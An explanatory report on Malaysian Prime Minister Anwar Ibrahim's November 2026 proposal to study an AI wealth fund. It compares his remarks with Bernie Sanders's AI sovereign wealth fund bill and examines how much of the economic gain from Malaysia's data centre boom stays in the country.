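# Malaysia's proposed AI wealth fund: what was said, how it could be financed and what it could pay citizens

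## What did Anwar Ibrahim propose?

Malaysia is studying a proposal for a public wealth fund that would collect part of the economic gains from artificial intelligence (AI) and share them with Malaysians. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim spoke about it on national television on 25 November 2026. He said he had told two ministries to look into the idea, and he cited a plan by the American senator Bernie Sanders for a fund that would pay dividends to Americans. Anwar said he agreed in principle. The coverage of his remarks includes no funding source, size or date for a Malaysian fund.

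### The basic terms

A sovereign wealth fund is a pool of investments that a state owns and manages for its public. The state pays in money, often from oil revenue, and the fund's managers use it to buy shares, bonds or property. The government can reinvest the returns, spend them on public services or hand them out. Sixty-seven countries have such funds, including Norway, China and the United Arab Emirates, according to Sanders's bill, as reported by Fortune (2026). Malaysia has had one, Khazanah Nasional, since 1993.

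A citizen dividend is a regular cash payment to every eligible citizen from the income of a public fund. A payout rule sets how much the fund may pay out each year. For example, a fund with 100 billion ringgit (RM100 billion, about US$24 billion) and a 4% payout rule could pay out RM4 billion a year, or RM400 each to ten million people. The fund would not shrink as long as its investments earned at least 4% a year.

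Agreeing to study a fund does not commit Anwar to sending citizens money. A government can have a fund without paying a dividend. Texas and New Mexico have had sovereign wealth funds for decades and, as Fortune noted, have used them mainly to pay for education. A government can also send citizens cash from ordinary taxes, without a fund.

The third term is the data centre, a building full of computers that store data and run software, including AI models, for users anywhere. A data centre in Malaysia may run a Californian company's model for a customer in Tokyo. Malaysia supplies the land, electricity and water, but most of the company's shareholders live elsewhere. Anwar would therefore often be dealing with foreign companies, whereas Sanders is dealing with companies based in his own country.

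### What he said on 25 November

Anwar spoke about the fund on "Di Sebalik Keputusan…" ("Behind the Decision…"), a special edition of the state broadcaster RTM's programme *Dialog Negara* ("National Dialogue"). It aired at 9 pm on RTM and other local channels. That morning, The Star's *Anwar to explain govt decisions in televised dialogue tonight* (2026) reported that he would take questions on government policy from panellists representing different sections of society. Awani's *Program wacana perlu diperbanyak, suburkan budaya dialog matang* listed the AI fund as one of eight subjects, alongside the rights of original residents in urban redevelopment, public health services, mental health education in schools, corruption, students' freedom of speech, civil service postings and the next general election. Anwar was answering a panel, so his words on the fund should carry less weight than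 a policy paper or a budget speech.

The fullest English account is Free Malaysia Today's *Govt studying wealth fund to share AI gains with people* (2026), a report from the national news agency, Bernama. Anwar said he had instructed the communications and digital ministries to examine options, and he cited Sanders's proposed legislation. "I agree in principle," he said, adding that the government could start "engaging" at once, before any law was in place.

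He gave the example of the minimum wage, which multinational companies in Malaysia have to pay like everyone else. They objected at first, he said, because low wages had brought them to the country, but they now have to accept that living standards have risen. He also mentioned firm conditions that Malaysia has already imposed on investors. These remarks suggest that he expects foreign companies to contribute to the fund, and to comply even if they object at first. In the reported remarks, he did not say this explicitly or mention a tax, levy or transfer of shares.

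Anwar's reason for the proposal, as reported by Free Malaysia Today, was that governments increasingly need to share the benefits of economic growth more widely because the spread of AI can deepen inequality. Economists who share that worry usually explain it through ownership. When software takes over work that people used to do, some of the income that went to wages goes to the owners of the software and machines, and far fewer people own such assets than have jobs. A public fund would give citizens a claim on some of the income that goes to owners. In a country like Malaysia, many of those owners are foreign, so their profits can leave the country altogether. Anwar presented the effect on inequality as a possibility, though, and a fund is only one of several ways to address it, along with wage rules, taxes and training.

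### The English and Malay reports

Bernama also issued a Malay report that night, which Free Malaysia Today published as *Kerajaan kaji tubuh dana kekayaan AI untuk manfaat rakyat* (2026). It differs from the English report in several places.

| Point | English report | Malay report, with a literal translation |
|---|---|---|
| Stage of the work | The government "is studying" a proposal | The government "akan mengkaji" (will study) a proposal |
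| Task of the ministries | To "examine possible options" | To carry out a "kajian terperinci" (detailed study) of possible steps, such as Sanders's proposal |
| Legislation | "We can start engaging now, even before legislation is in place" | "malah tidak tunggu tentang undang-undang" (indeed, not waiting about the law) |
| Minimum wage | Multinational companies "have to comply, too" | A "syarat" (condition) that multinational companies must obey |

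The row on legislation matters most. In the English sentence, the government starts talking to companies first and a law comes later. The Malay clause has no word for "engaging" and no subject, so a listener has to work out who is not waiting, and for which law.

The Malay has at least three possible readings. Anwar may have meant that consultation can begin early, as the English report has it. He may have meant, more strongly, that the government could require contributions without passing a new law, for instance by making them a condition of investment approval. His next sentence, about conditions that multinationals must obey, gives this reading some support, although the minimum wage is an awkward example because that obligation itself rests on legislation. Finally, "the law" may refer to the US legislation that Sanders wants, which Bernama discusses in the preceding sentence. Anwar would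 then be saying only that Malaysia need not wait for the US Congress.

The Malay text is probably closer to what Anwar said. Bernama's editors put small corrections in brackets inside the Malay quotation, as people do when they transcribe speech, while the English reads like a tidied translation. Even so, the mildest reading is the safest to rely on, because Bernama chose it for its own English version within hours of the broadcast. If Anwar meant early consultation, a company planning a data centre can expect meetings but owes nothing until Parliament acts. If he meant conditions imposed without a law, the company could face a new demand the next time it applies for an approval.

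The reports also differ on how firm the plan is. The Star's *Govt exploring setting up AI wealth fund for Malaysians, says PM Anwar* (2026) reported that the government "will study whether to set up a fund", which means it could decide against one. Neither Bernama report contradicts this. The English phrase "is studying" might suggest that work has already begun, but no terms of reference, study team or consultation paper has appeared.

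### What he left open

The proposal lacks most of the details a policy would need, including a rate, a sum and a source of money. It is unclear whether the fund would hold shares in AI companies, as Sanders's would, or invest in ordinary assets. It is also unclear whether Khazanah, another existing institution or a new one would manage it. The ministries have no public deadline.

A dividend for Malaysians is less certain than the headlines may suggest. The Bernama reports mention dividends only when describing Sanders's plan for Americans. For Malaysia, the English report describes a fund that would let people "share in the economic gains", and the Malay one refers to ensuring that the people enjoy the benefits too. Those phrases could mean cash payments, but they could also mean scholarships, clinics or a top-up to retirement savings. If the fund did make payments, someone would still have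 to decide whether children and Malaysians living abroad qualify, and whether rich households get the same amount as poor ones.

"I agree in principle" is also ambiguous. Anwar could have been agreeing that citizens should share in the gains from AI, that a fund is a good way to do it, or that the state should take a large stake in AI companies. Agreeing only that citizens should share in the gains commits him to very little, while taking a large stake would be a drastic step. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, describes a bill that would give the American public 50% of the largest AI companies. The reported remarks don't show Anwar endorsing that figure or any other.

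### Who would decide

The two ministries given the task were a single ministry until December 2023. The Communications Ministry, under Fahmi Fadzil, oversees broadcasting and telecommunications, and RTM is part of it. The Digital Ministry, under Gobind Singh Deo, handles the digital economy and AI policy.

The Digital Ministry also launched AI Malaysia, the country's new AI agency, on 28 July, according to MyDIGITAL's *Official launch of AI Malaysia* (2026). Bernama's *Digital Ministry Studying Incentives To Promote AI Use In 2027 Budget* (2026) reports that less than three weeks later Gobind said the agency needed significant funding to mobilise expertise. Anwar's reported instruction went to the ministries and did not mention the agency, though the agency would be an obvious source of technical advice for the Digital Ministry.

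In August, Gobind said his ministry was looking for incentives to get more people and businesses using AI. It now also has to consider how the state might collect part of the proceeds. Many countries subsidise an industry while taxing its profits, but officials who are courting AI companies may be less inclined than others to design a charge on them.

The communications and digital ministries do not collect taxes or manage the state's investments. The Finance Ministry does both and also prepares the budget. Anwar is finance minister as well as prime minister, according to a Bernama photo caption in Awani's *AI penting namun nilai kemanusiaan tidak boleh diabai* (2026). The finance minister is not on the list of those studying the fund, perhaps because Anwar thinks it is too early to involve the Treasury, or because he sees no need to instruct a ministry he already runs. A fund financed by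 a new tax would have to go through the Finance Ministry and then Parliament, and the communications and digital ministers could only recommend it.

### The budget and the coming election

Anwar had presented the 2027 budget of RM459.8 billion (about US$110 billion) on 9 October, less than seven weeks before the broadcast. CNA's *Malaysia to raise minimum wages, expand tax relief in spending boost* (2026) reported that he pledged reforms to let the country's strong growth trickle down to ordinary Malaysians. The AI fund has the same theme, but he proposed it too late for that budget, and the next one is due in October 2027 on the usual calendar.

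By then the country may have voted. On the night of the broadcast, The Star also reported Anwar's view that the general election was likely "before or after" National Day 2027, which falls on 31 August. Sinar Harian's *PRU16* (2026) reported that he asked all sides to be patient about the date. Parliament's five-year term runs out in December 2027, so he cannot put the vote off for long. In *Malaysia politics*, an August video report for the Singapore broadcaster CNA, Ariffin (2026) spoke of a series of electoral setbacks for Anwar's coalition, Pakatan Harapan.

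Anwar's concern about who gains from AI predates the campaign season. In April, he tied the country's digital plans to "equity and social justice" and said Malaysia did not intend to remain merely a consumer of AI, as reported in The Star's *Msia wants to ensure AI benefits the people, says PM Anwar* (2026). Ten days before the broadcast, he told the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (Asean) in Manila not to let the commercial interests of a handful of technology giants shape the future of AI, as reported in The Star's *Anwar warns against tech giants dominating AI development, governance* (2026). The fund seems to be a new response to this concern, since neither report mentions one. Its timing and likely appeal to voters are also consistent with an election promise.

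The election affects the study whatever his motive was. If the ministries take six months to write a detailed report, they will deliver it at the end of May 2027, about three months before the likely polling period. That leaves enough time to announce a fund but very little to draft a law, consult the companies and get a bill through both houses of Parliament.

### Reactions

Fahmi was in the audience at RTM's headquarters and posted on Facebook afterwards. The passages of his post quoted in Awani's *Kepimpinan PM Anwar berpaksikan kepentingan rakyat* praise Anwar as a leader who puts the people's interests first. They do not mention the fund, although Fahmi's ministry is one of the two that must study it. About a week earlier, Fahmi had said the government was committed to stronger policies, support structures and high-speed digital infrastructure, to protect Malaysians and capture the full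 economic benefits of AI. Those remarks, reported in Awani's *Kerajaan komited lindungi rakyat Malaysia, manfaatkan sepenuhnya faedah ekonomi AI* (2026), concerned the gains to the country as a whole and did not address how to divide them.

General news searches found no later statement about the fund from Fahmi or Gobind, and no response from the opposition, employers, unions or economists. The searches did not cover each group's own statements, so some may have commented without being widely reported.

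## What is the Sanders plan, and how much of it could Malaysia copy?

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced his bill on 18 June 2026. It would make the largest AI companies in the United States give half their shares to a public fund, which would vote those shares and pay part of its income to Americans. Malaysia could copy the fund and most of its rules, but not the tax, paid in shares, that would fill it, because Malaysian law does not govern the shares of the American companies Sanders has in mind.

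### Which companies would pay

The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* covers any company or partnership with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI. Gross receipts are income before costs, so a company could owe the tax while making a loss. Four kinds of business count: running AI data centres, making the chips and other equipment for them, developing or selling large AI models, and making advanced robots. A model counts as large if training it took at least 10<sup>25</sup> calculations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros).

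OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each had well over $200 million in AI revenue in 2025, according to Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026). The $200 million threshold is low for this industry, so it would probably cover many companies the public has never heard of.

Some of these companies also have large businesses outside AI. The bill would give them 90 days to split off the AI part, and the tax would apply only to that part. It is hard to see how Google could do this in 90 days, since it has built AI into its search engine.

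### How a company would pay in shares

The company would issue new shares to the US Treasury until the Treasury owned half the company, rather than hand over cash or existing shares. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, a critique from a Washington think tank, gives an example. A company with 100 shares would have to create another 100 for the Treasury. If the company was worth $1,000, each share would fall from $10 to $5, and an investor's ten shares would be worth $50 instead of $100.

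Companies normally need approval from their directors or shareholders to issue so many shares. The bill would override any such rule in a company's charter. A company that underpaid would have to raise the government's stake to 60%.

The bill would also apply this tax to every later share issue, although Sanders calls it a one-time tax. If the company sold 20 new shares to investors, it would have to give the Treasury another 20 for free. In effect, for every $100 investors put in, $50 of the value would go to the fund. Investors would demand a much lower price, so companies would have a strong reason to borrow instead. For young AI companies, which need a lot of new capital, this may be a bigger problem than the original transfer.

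The bill also covers companies that try to move abroad. A company that reorganised under a foreign parent would generally still count as American if its old shareholders owned more than half of the new parent. It would also count if its managers and at least a quarter of its staff, payroll, assets or income stayed in the United States. There is an exception for companies with substantial business in their new home country.

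### Who would control the votes

A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund. The president would nominate the members from lists supplied by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, and the Senate would confirm them. At most four could belong to the same party. Members could not own shares in the companies concerned or have worked for one in the previous two years. The majority leader and the Speaker would control the lists, which Senator Bernie Sanders's office describes as bipartisan. They would have to consult a senior committee member from the minority party on five of the seven seats, but nobody on the other two.

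The commission would vote the fund's shares and choose as many directors of each company as those shares allowed. Those directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and solvency, even when this cost the company money. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block any proposal that needed a majority. It could not pass one if all the other shareholders voted against it, but many small shareholders never vote, so it would usually win.

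Sanders cares about this power at least as much as the money. He wants the public to have "the ability to stand up and say no" to harmful AI developments, as Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reported.

### The $1,000 payment

Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at current valuations, and that a 5% annual dividend could pay everyone in America more than $1,000. The arithmetic is right. The United States has about 340 million people, so $1,000 each would cost $340 billion a year, which is 4.9% of $7 trillion. (A headline in Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) multiplied the payment by twelve.)

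The full 5% would be $350 billion. Paying the cheques would leave about $10 billion for the commission's costs and for the health care, education and housing that the bill mentions. At least at first, Congress could not pay everyone $1,000 and also fund a large housing programme from the same money.

The bill also does not guarantee the cheques. It would authorise Congress to spend 5% of the fund's average market value each year, but Congress would still have to vote for the spending and decide how much to pay out in cash.

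The biggest difficulty is finding the cash. No payout could require the fund to sell shares, and Roll Call reported that the fund could not sell them at all. The money would have to come from dividends, the cash that companies pay their shareholders. A company has to pay the same dividend on every share of the same kind, so private shareholders would get as much as the fund. To deliver $340 billion to the public, the companies would have to pay out $680 billion a year.

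Munis (2026) pointed out in *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’* that many of the companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have no profits to distribute. If the companies as a group paid 1% of their value in dividends, the fund would receive $70 billion, or about $206 per person. The payout rule would not solve this, because it depends on share prices. In a boom, the amount Congress may spend would rise even if the companies paid no dividends.

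The estimate also depends on share prices holding up. Sanders assumes the companies would still be worth $14 trillion together after the government took half their shares, which would make its stake worth $7 trillion. If nervous investors drove share prices down by 30%, the fund would start at $4.9 trillion and a 5% payout would be about $720 each. For the payments to keep up with the cost of living, the companies would have to pay out 5% a year while their share prices rose with inflation.

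OpenAI would supply only a small part of the $7 trillion fund. Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI* (2026) put OpenAI's value at more than $850 billion in June. Half of that is about $425 billion, or 6% of the fund. Most of the money would have to come from other companies, probably including chipmakers and the AI businesses of the technology giants.

### The argument from shared knowledge

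Sanders argues that AI companies built their products from something that belongs to everyone. Developers train language models on enormous quantities of text written by people all over the world, most of whom the developers didn't pay. "Every tweet that you send out, every email that you send out" is part of AI, he told reporters, according to Munis. He concludes that the public should share in the wealth, as it would if a company drilled for oil on public land. The official summary, also titled *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that the models learned from the "collective experience, knowledge, [and] learnings of humanity".

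This is a good argument for some public share, but it does not show why the share should be half. Engineers, investors and chip designers also contributed, and the argument does not show how to divide the credit. It also applies less well to chipmakers, which sell hardware their own engineers designed. Their claim to their profits does not obviously depend on what people wrote online.

### Objections to the bill

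Many critics regard the bill as a seizure of property, since shareholders would lose half of what they own and get nothing in return. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, contrasts it with the funds of Norway and Alaska, whose governments already owned or controlled the resources that paid for them, as Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*. Sanders would reply that the public owned the raw material here too. The dispute is about whether people who write something that a company later uses have a claim on that company. Copyright law gives authors some rights over their work, but it does not usually make them part-owners of the companies that use it.

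The American Action Forum is more worried about political control. Directors who must put public goals ahead of the company's interests could favour the government's friends, and suppliers might start to care more about their relationship with the White House than about their products. The same commission would have directors at rival companies. The bill forbids it to coordinate how these companies compete, but the think tank doubts that anyone could enforce this when all the directors have the same instructions. DeHaven adds that a government cannot neutrally regulate companies it partly owns.

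Sanders answers that a handful of executives now make these decisions without answering to the public. The bill would also require the commission to publish its votes every quarter, which would help voters see what it did. But a president could still nominate loyal commissioners, and the bill's supporters might not trust the commission under a president they dislike.

Share prices may also fall, and families who rely on the payment could then lose it. Alaska's oil-funded dividend fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,312 in 2023, according to the bill's findings. When reporters asked about companies that make no profit, Sanders said, "We're not buying it. We're getting it." He is right that the Treasury would not lose money it had spent, and the bill would ban bailouts of AI companies from the fund.

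Other critics told The Center Square, a news service, that the bill would put American companies at a disadvantage and drive them offshore. The bill's rules against moving would stop some existing companies from leaving, but they would do less to stop engineers from founding new ones in Canada or Singapore.

Outside the United States, the most important objection is that only Americans would benefit. Sanders says that AI rests on the knowledge of humanity. That includes Malaysians, whose news reports and forum posts developers can also collect from the internet, but his fund would pay them nothing. Sanders could fairly reply that he represents Americans and that other governments can set up their own funds, but that is a poor answer for a country without large AI companies.

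### Other American proposals

The idea of a public stake in AI has support well beyond Sanders. In early June, President Donald Trump spoke of giving the public "pieces" of the industry so that the public "essentially becomes a partner", Roll Call reported. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) called Sanders' bill a "supercharged version" of what the administration was already discussing. Trump had ordered work on a national sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, without linking it to AI.

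Little has come of that fund. The administration has instead bought into companies one at a time, with 30 deals worth $27 billion since January 2025, according to *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (Schena, 2026). Schena, who studies sovereign wealth funds at Tufts University, notes that the income goes to the government and isn't set aside for any particular use. His point, which applies to any country, is that owning shares in AI companies does not by itself help workers who lose their jobs.

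The administration has not agreed on what to do with a stake. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favours a sovereign wealth fund, Munis reported, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would put the shares into Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children. Vice President JD Vance dislikes the idea of an annual cash payment. He told podcast host Steven Bartlett that redistribution makes poor people dependent on rich people, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*. He prefers "pre-distribution", meaning giving ordinary people a seat at the bargaining table.

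Sanders's bill shares Vance's aim of giving the public a say, which it would do through votes and directors, and it would also pay out money. In the reported remarks, Vance did not explain how large the public's stake should be or who would represent the public.

OpenAI proposed a "public wealth fund" in April 2026, two months before the bill. Companies would donate shares to it voluntarily, Fortune reported, and the government would probably still need permission from Congress to hold them. Altman told Sanders that he agreed the public should have equity but could not support 50%. A much smaller stake of 5% in a company worth $850 billion would be worth $42.5 billion, or a one-time $125 per American.

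Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has suggested national sovereign wealth funds with stakes in AI. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June that if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, governments could finance a basic income by taxing the relevant companies or raising capital gains tax. Malaysia could adapt a tax on companies' local income more easily than a tax on their shares.

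### Public opinion and the bill's prospects

Americans like the idea, at least as pollsters have described it. The polling company Verasight surveyed 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June for its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026). It told about half of them that "a Senator" had proposed making AI companies "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public", and 69% were in favour. It told the other half that the senator was Sanders, and 64% were in favour.

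The five-point gap could be chance, since the margin of error for each half of the sample is about four points. Among Republicans, support fell from 59% to 48% when the question named Sanders, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026).

The 69% figure probably overstates how firmly people hold this view. Most supporters said they were only "somewhat" in favour, and the bill was at most a day old. Verasight offered four answers, from strong support to strong opposition, with no option for people who were unsure. It did not tell respondents that existing shareholders would lose half their stake. Earlier that month, Verasight had let a different sample choose as many policies as they liked from a list of AI policies. About 40% picked a tax-and-dividend idea, which was still the most popular choice, according to Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to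 focus on AI* (2026).

The bill, S. 4825, had no cosponsors when Sanders introduced it, and Roll Call judged it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. It was still in committee in mid-August, according to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). Anwar cited the plan on 25 November 2026, 39 days before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The bill will lapse then unless both houses pass it first, but Sanders can reintroduce it in the next Congress.

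### What Malaysia could copy

Congress can order an American company to issue shares because American law governs the company. Malaysia's Parliament has similar power over companies incorporated in Malaysia. It could pass a law ordering OpenAI to issue shares to a Malaysian fund, but OpenAI could ignore it, and American courts probably wouldn't enforce it. Malaysia could threaten to shut the company out of its market until it agreed, but that would be a negotiation, and the company could leave.

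Malaysia can reach only the local subsidiary, a separate company that the American parent owns and uses to do business in Malaysia. Half of a subsidiary may be worth very little. Suppose a subsidiary runs a data centre in Johor for its parent at a cost of RM500 million a year, and the parent pays it those costs plus 5%. The subsidiary makes a profit of RM25 million a year. If it paid all of that to its shareholders, a fund with half the shares would get RM12.5 million before tax, or about 37 sen for each of Malaysia's 34 million people. The parent might earn billions from the AI models running in the building, but it would record that money in its accounts outside Malaysia.

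The parent could reduce the value of the shares further by lending money to the subsidiary. If a data centre costs RM10 billion and the parent lends RM9 billion of that, the shares are worth about RM1 billion, and half of them are worth about RM500 million. Tax officials can challenge loans and prices that unrelated companies would not have agreed to. But even at fair prices, a company that only houses and runs computers earns much less than the company that owns a successful AI model.

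A Malaysian version of the tax could also hurt local AI companies more than foreign ones. A Malaysian-owned company has its parent in Malaysia, so it would lose half of its whole business, while an American competitor would lose only half of its Malaysian subsidiary.

| Part of the Sanders plan | Could Malaysia copy it? |
|---|---|
| Half the shares of the largest AI companies | Only for Malaysian companies and local subsidiaries, not for American parents |
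| Votes on how companies develop AI | No, because a subsidiary's directors do not make those decisions |
| A test for which data centres count, such as a capacity above 20 megawatts with liquid cooling | Yes, because inspectors can check it on site |
| A 5% payout rule | Yes, once the fund has assets that earn enough |
| Limits on party membership, a ban on owning AI shares, and published votes | Yes, with changes to suit Malaysian institutions |

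Malaysia can also charge for what happens inside its borders, including a data centre's electricity use, its land and buildings, and sales to Malaysian customers. A fund could use the cash to buy shares in the listed American parents. It would have to pay full price, so it would acquire shares far more slowly than Sanders's fund.

Malaysia is unlikely to match payments on the American scale. Paying each Malaysian US$1,000 a year would cost about RM142 billion, nearly a third of the 2027 federal budget. To cover that by paying out 5% of its value a year, the fund would need about RM2.8 trillion.

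If Congress ever passed the bill, Washington would have a direct financial reason to object to a Malaysian levy, because the American public would own half of the companies that Malaysia wanted to charge. A levy that cost those companies $100 million would reduce the value of the American fund's share by up to $50 million.

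## Who gains from AI in Malaysia now?

Malaysians already earn money from AI, mostly by building and supplying data centres for foreign companies. But most of a data centre's cost is imported equipment, and the owners, who are often foreign, keep the profit. The centres employ few people once they open, and the government gives the largest ones generous tax breaks.

### How much companies have promised and built

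Malaysia approved RM385.7 billion (about US$94 billion) of data centre investment between 2021 and mid-2026. In the first half of 2026, it approved RM95.8 billion of data centre and cloud computing projects, almost 44% of all investment approved in that period. *Malaysia's data centre boom* (Gopalan, 2026) cites a Bernama report for both figures.

Approval only means the government has cleared a company's plan, so electricity use is a better guide to what is running. EdgeProp (2026) reported that data centres were using 1,102 megawatts in April 2026, about 54% of the maximum the government had approved for them. By August, data centre projects had approval for 12,300 megawatts, according to The Star's *12.3GW energy capacity approved for data centres as of August, Parliament told* (2026). April's use was about 9% of that.

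Nobody knows how much of the rest companies will build. The government expects the centres' peak demand to reach 8,390 megawatts by 2030. *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026), by the ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office, which monitors the region's economies, projects a capacity of only 3,000 to 4,000 megawatts by 2029. The one-year difference in dates cannot explain a gap that large. If the ministries plan a fund around a charge on data centres, their revenue forecast could be wrong by a factor of two, whatever rate they choose.

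Johor, the state next to Singapore, had about 80% of Malaysia's operating data centre capacity in 2024. The area around Kuala Lumpur has more centres, but they are small. Singapore paused approvals of large new centres from 2019 to 2022, so investors went to Johor instead. Johor now has 76 of Malaysia's 187 operating and planned centres, and residents have protested against the pace of building, according to Pinsent Masons' *What the numbers tell us about Malaysia's data centre boom* (2026).

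A much larger investment may follow. On 24 October 2026, Anwar said that a "global investor", which he did not name, planned to put US$50 billion (RM204.3 billion) into AI, new technology and data centres (The Star, *Anwar says 'global investor' has chosen Malaysia for US$50bil tech sector investment*, 2026). Two days later, *SoftBank weighs a $50 billion AI bet on Malaysia* (Ganglani, 2026) identified the investor as SoftBank, a Japanese technology group. The sum equals about a tenth of Malaysia's annual output and more than half of all the data centre investment since 2021. Sarawak, a state on the island of Borneo, confirmed that it would receive part of the money (The Star, *Sarawak included in US$50bil AI, data centre investment, says Abang Jo*, 2026). SoftBank was still "weighing" the plan, so this investment is less certain than the approved projects, some of which may also never be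 built.

### Who earns money from construction

Suppose a foreign company spends RM10 billion on a data centre in Johor. It pays a local landowner for the site and a contractor for the building, and the contractor buys Malaysian cement, steel and glass. Most of the budget goes on chips, servers, generators and cooling systems, which Malaysia mainly imports. AMRO estimates that about 30% of the value added from capital spending stays in the country. On that estimate, people and companies in Malaysia would earn about RM3 billion from the project, and foreigners about RM7 billion.

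Foreign companies often also own the Malaysian factories that make equipment for the largest data centres. Wiwynn and Supermicro assemble server racks in Malaysia, so Malaysian workers earn wages while the profits go to the companies' shareholders. Malaysian firms mostly make simpler racks for small data centres.

The imports are large enough to affect the national accounts. Malaysia's current account surplus, roughly what the country earns from abroad minus what it pays, fell from RM16.7 billion in the first quarter of 2025 to RM300 million in the second, according to The Star's *Growth still steady, says BNM governor* (2025). The governor of Bank Negara Malaysia, the central bank, said data centre construction and upgrades caused most of the increase in imports, VietnamPlus (2025) reported.

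These imports do little to make Malaysians richer, though they do not make them poorer, because the foreign company is spending its own money on its own chips. The headline value of an investment, such as RM10 billion, is therefore a poor guide to how much the country benefits.

The income that stays in Malaysia is still large enough to matter. The economy grew by 5.5% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and non-residential building and civil engineering grew by 16.7%, according to AsiaOne's *Data centre boom powers Malaysia's Q3 GDP to 5.5% expansion, DOSM says* (2026). The statistics department said data centres drove that construction. The construction income will last only while companies keep starting new projects, because builders earn nothing more from a centre once it is finished.

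### What a running data centre pays for

More of the money stays in Malaysia after a centre opens. AMRO estimates that about 70% of operating costs is value added locally, mostly through rent and utilities. If the centre in the example cost RM500 million a year to run, about RM350 million of that would be income in Malaysia.

Much of it would go to Tenaga Nasional, the electricity company in Peninsular Malaysia. Tenaga buys fuel, including imported coal, so some of this money leaves the country again. Malaysia's average electricity price was the lowest of the five large Southeast Asian economies that AMRO compared, although a new tariff in July 2025 may have raised data centres' bills by 10–14%.

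Other electricity users could lose out if supply does not keep up with demand. Data centres used a record 9.3% of the country's electricity in the second week of August 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysian data centres guzzle more power as temperatures soar* (2026). The energy ministry expects their share to be 11% in 2027 and 21% by 2050, according to The Straits Times' *Data centres to double Malaysian electricity demand by 2050* (2026).

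The research firm BMI is more worried about the next few years. It forecasts that Johor's new data centres will need more than 90% of the extra electricity the peninsula generates by 2031, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia data center boom to strain electricity supply* (2026). That would leave less than 10% for all other new factories, shops and homes.

The government says developers will pay the full cost of upgrading the electricity and water networks for data centres, so that households don't have to (Bernama, 2025). The principle is right but may be hard to apply. Tenaga plans to spend RM43 billion on its grid, which everyone uses, so someone has to decide how much of a new power line is for data centres. The centres also use only about half the power approved for them. If Tenaga builds for demand that never comes, households are protected only if the contracts require developers to pay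 anyway.

Data centres pay state water companies a special tariff and an upfront charge for cooling water. The energy and water minister, Fadillah Yusof, said these cover the cost of building and maintaining the supply, according to EdgeProp's *Water supply to data centres only 21% to 28% of initial requests*. If they cover only that cost, they leave nothing for a wealth fund. Fadillah had no estimate of the revenue because most of the centres were still at the planning stage.

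Wages are a very small part of the total. AMRO says most centres have only 30 to 50 permanent jobs. *Extracting green premium from data centres* (Zaikariah, 2026), a research note from the Malaysian think tank ISIS, says a very large one may employ as few as 150 people. To get the full tax incentives, a company must pay its local staff at least RM5,000 a month. At that wage, 150 people would earn RM9 million a year between them, less than 2% of the RM500 million in the example. Even if the average wage were three times as high, the share would be about 5%.

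The government's own figures also suggest that data centres create few jobs for the money invested. By June 2025, it had given tax incentives to 25 data centre projects worth RM144.4 billion, which it expected to create 1,429 jobs, The Vibes reported. That is 57 jobs per project, or about RM101 million of investment for each job. The true number is higher because maintenance and repair firms hire people too, but they would need to hire thousands to change that conclusion.

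Human Resources Minister R Ramanan accepts that data centre jobs do not rise in proportion to investment. He said most of the money goes on equipment and the jobs are mainly high-skilled, according to Malaysiakini's *Number of data centre jobs not proportional to announced investment value* (2026). He gave no figure for the jobs created so far. Some of the skilled jobs may be hard to fill, because many Malaysians with the right training can earn more in Singapore.

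### Tax and profit

Under the main incentive scheme, a new data centre company can get an allowance of up to 100% of its qualifying capital spending. It can subtract the allowance from its taxable income for up to ten years, according to White & Case's *What is propelling Malaysia's data centre boom?*. The company can also take the usual deduction for equipment as it wears out.

Suppose the RM10 billion centre has a taxable income of RM400 million a year. At Malaysia's normal company tax rate of 24%, it would owe RM96 million a year, or RM960 million over ten years. With the full allowance, it could subtract up to RM10 billion from its income. Its taxable income over those ten years would total only RM4 billion, so it would owe no ordinary company tax. A top-up tax, which raises the rate on some large multinationals to 15%, might recover part of the RM960 million.

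Companies can choose a special tax rate of 10% or 15% instead of the allowance. In the example, the tax would be RM40 million or RM60 million a year. A company with high profits and little equipment might prefer the special rate, but a data centre is nearly all equipment, so the allowance will usually be worth more.

The profit after tax belongs to the owner, who can reinvest it in Malaysia or take it home. Companies have a good reason to reinvest while they are expanding. As building slows, owners are likely to take more of the profit home, while construction work also declines.

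Gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of the economy, includes the profit that a foreign-owned data centre makes in Johor. Gross national income subtracts the part that belongs to foreigners, so it is a better measure of what Malaysians gain. The central bank governor said in November 2025 that data centres had begun to add to Malaysia's exports of services, according to The Star's *Bank Negara cautiously optimistic on FDI inflow into Malaysian in 2026* (2025). But export figures, like GDP, include foreign owners' profit. When a Californian company's data centre in Johor sells computing to a customer in Tokyo, the whole sale counts as a Malaysian export.

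### The central bank's study

Bank Negara examined these questions in *From bytes to bucks: The economics of data centres in Malaysia*, published on 20 November 2025. Gopalan summarises several of its findings. Data centres usually create fewer jobs than manufacturing because they are automated and engineers can run much of the work remotely. Malaysia imports much of the specialised equipment, which limits local income and the transfer of technology to Malaysian firms. Foreign owners can eventually take their profits home.

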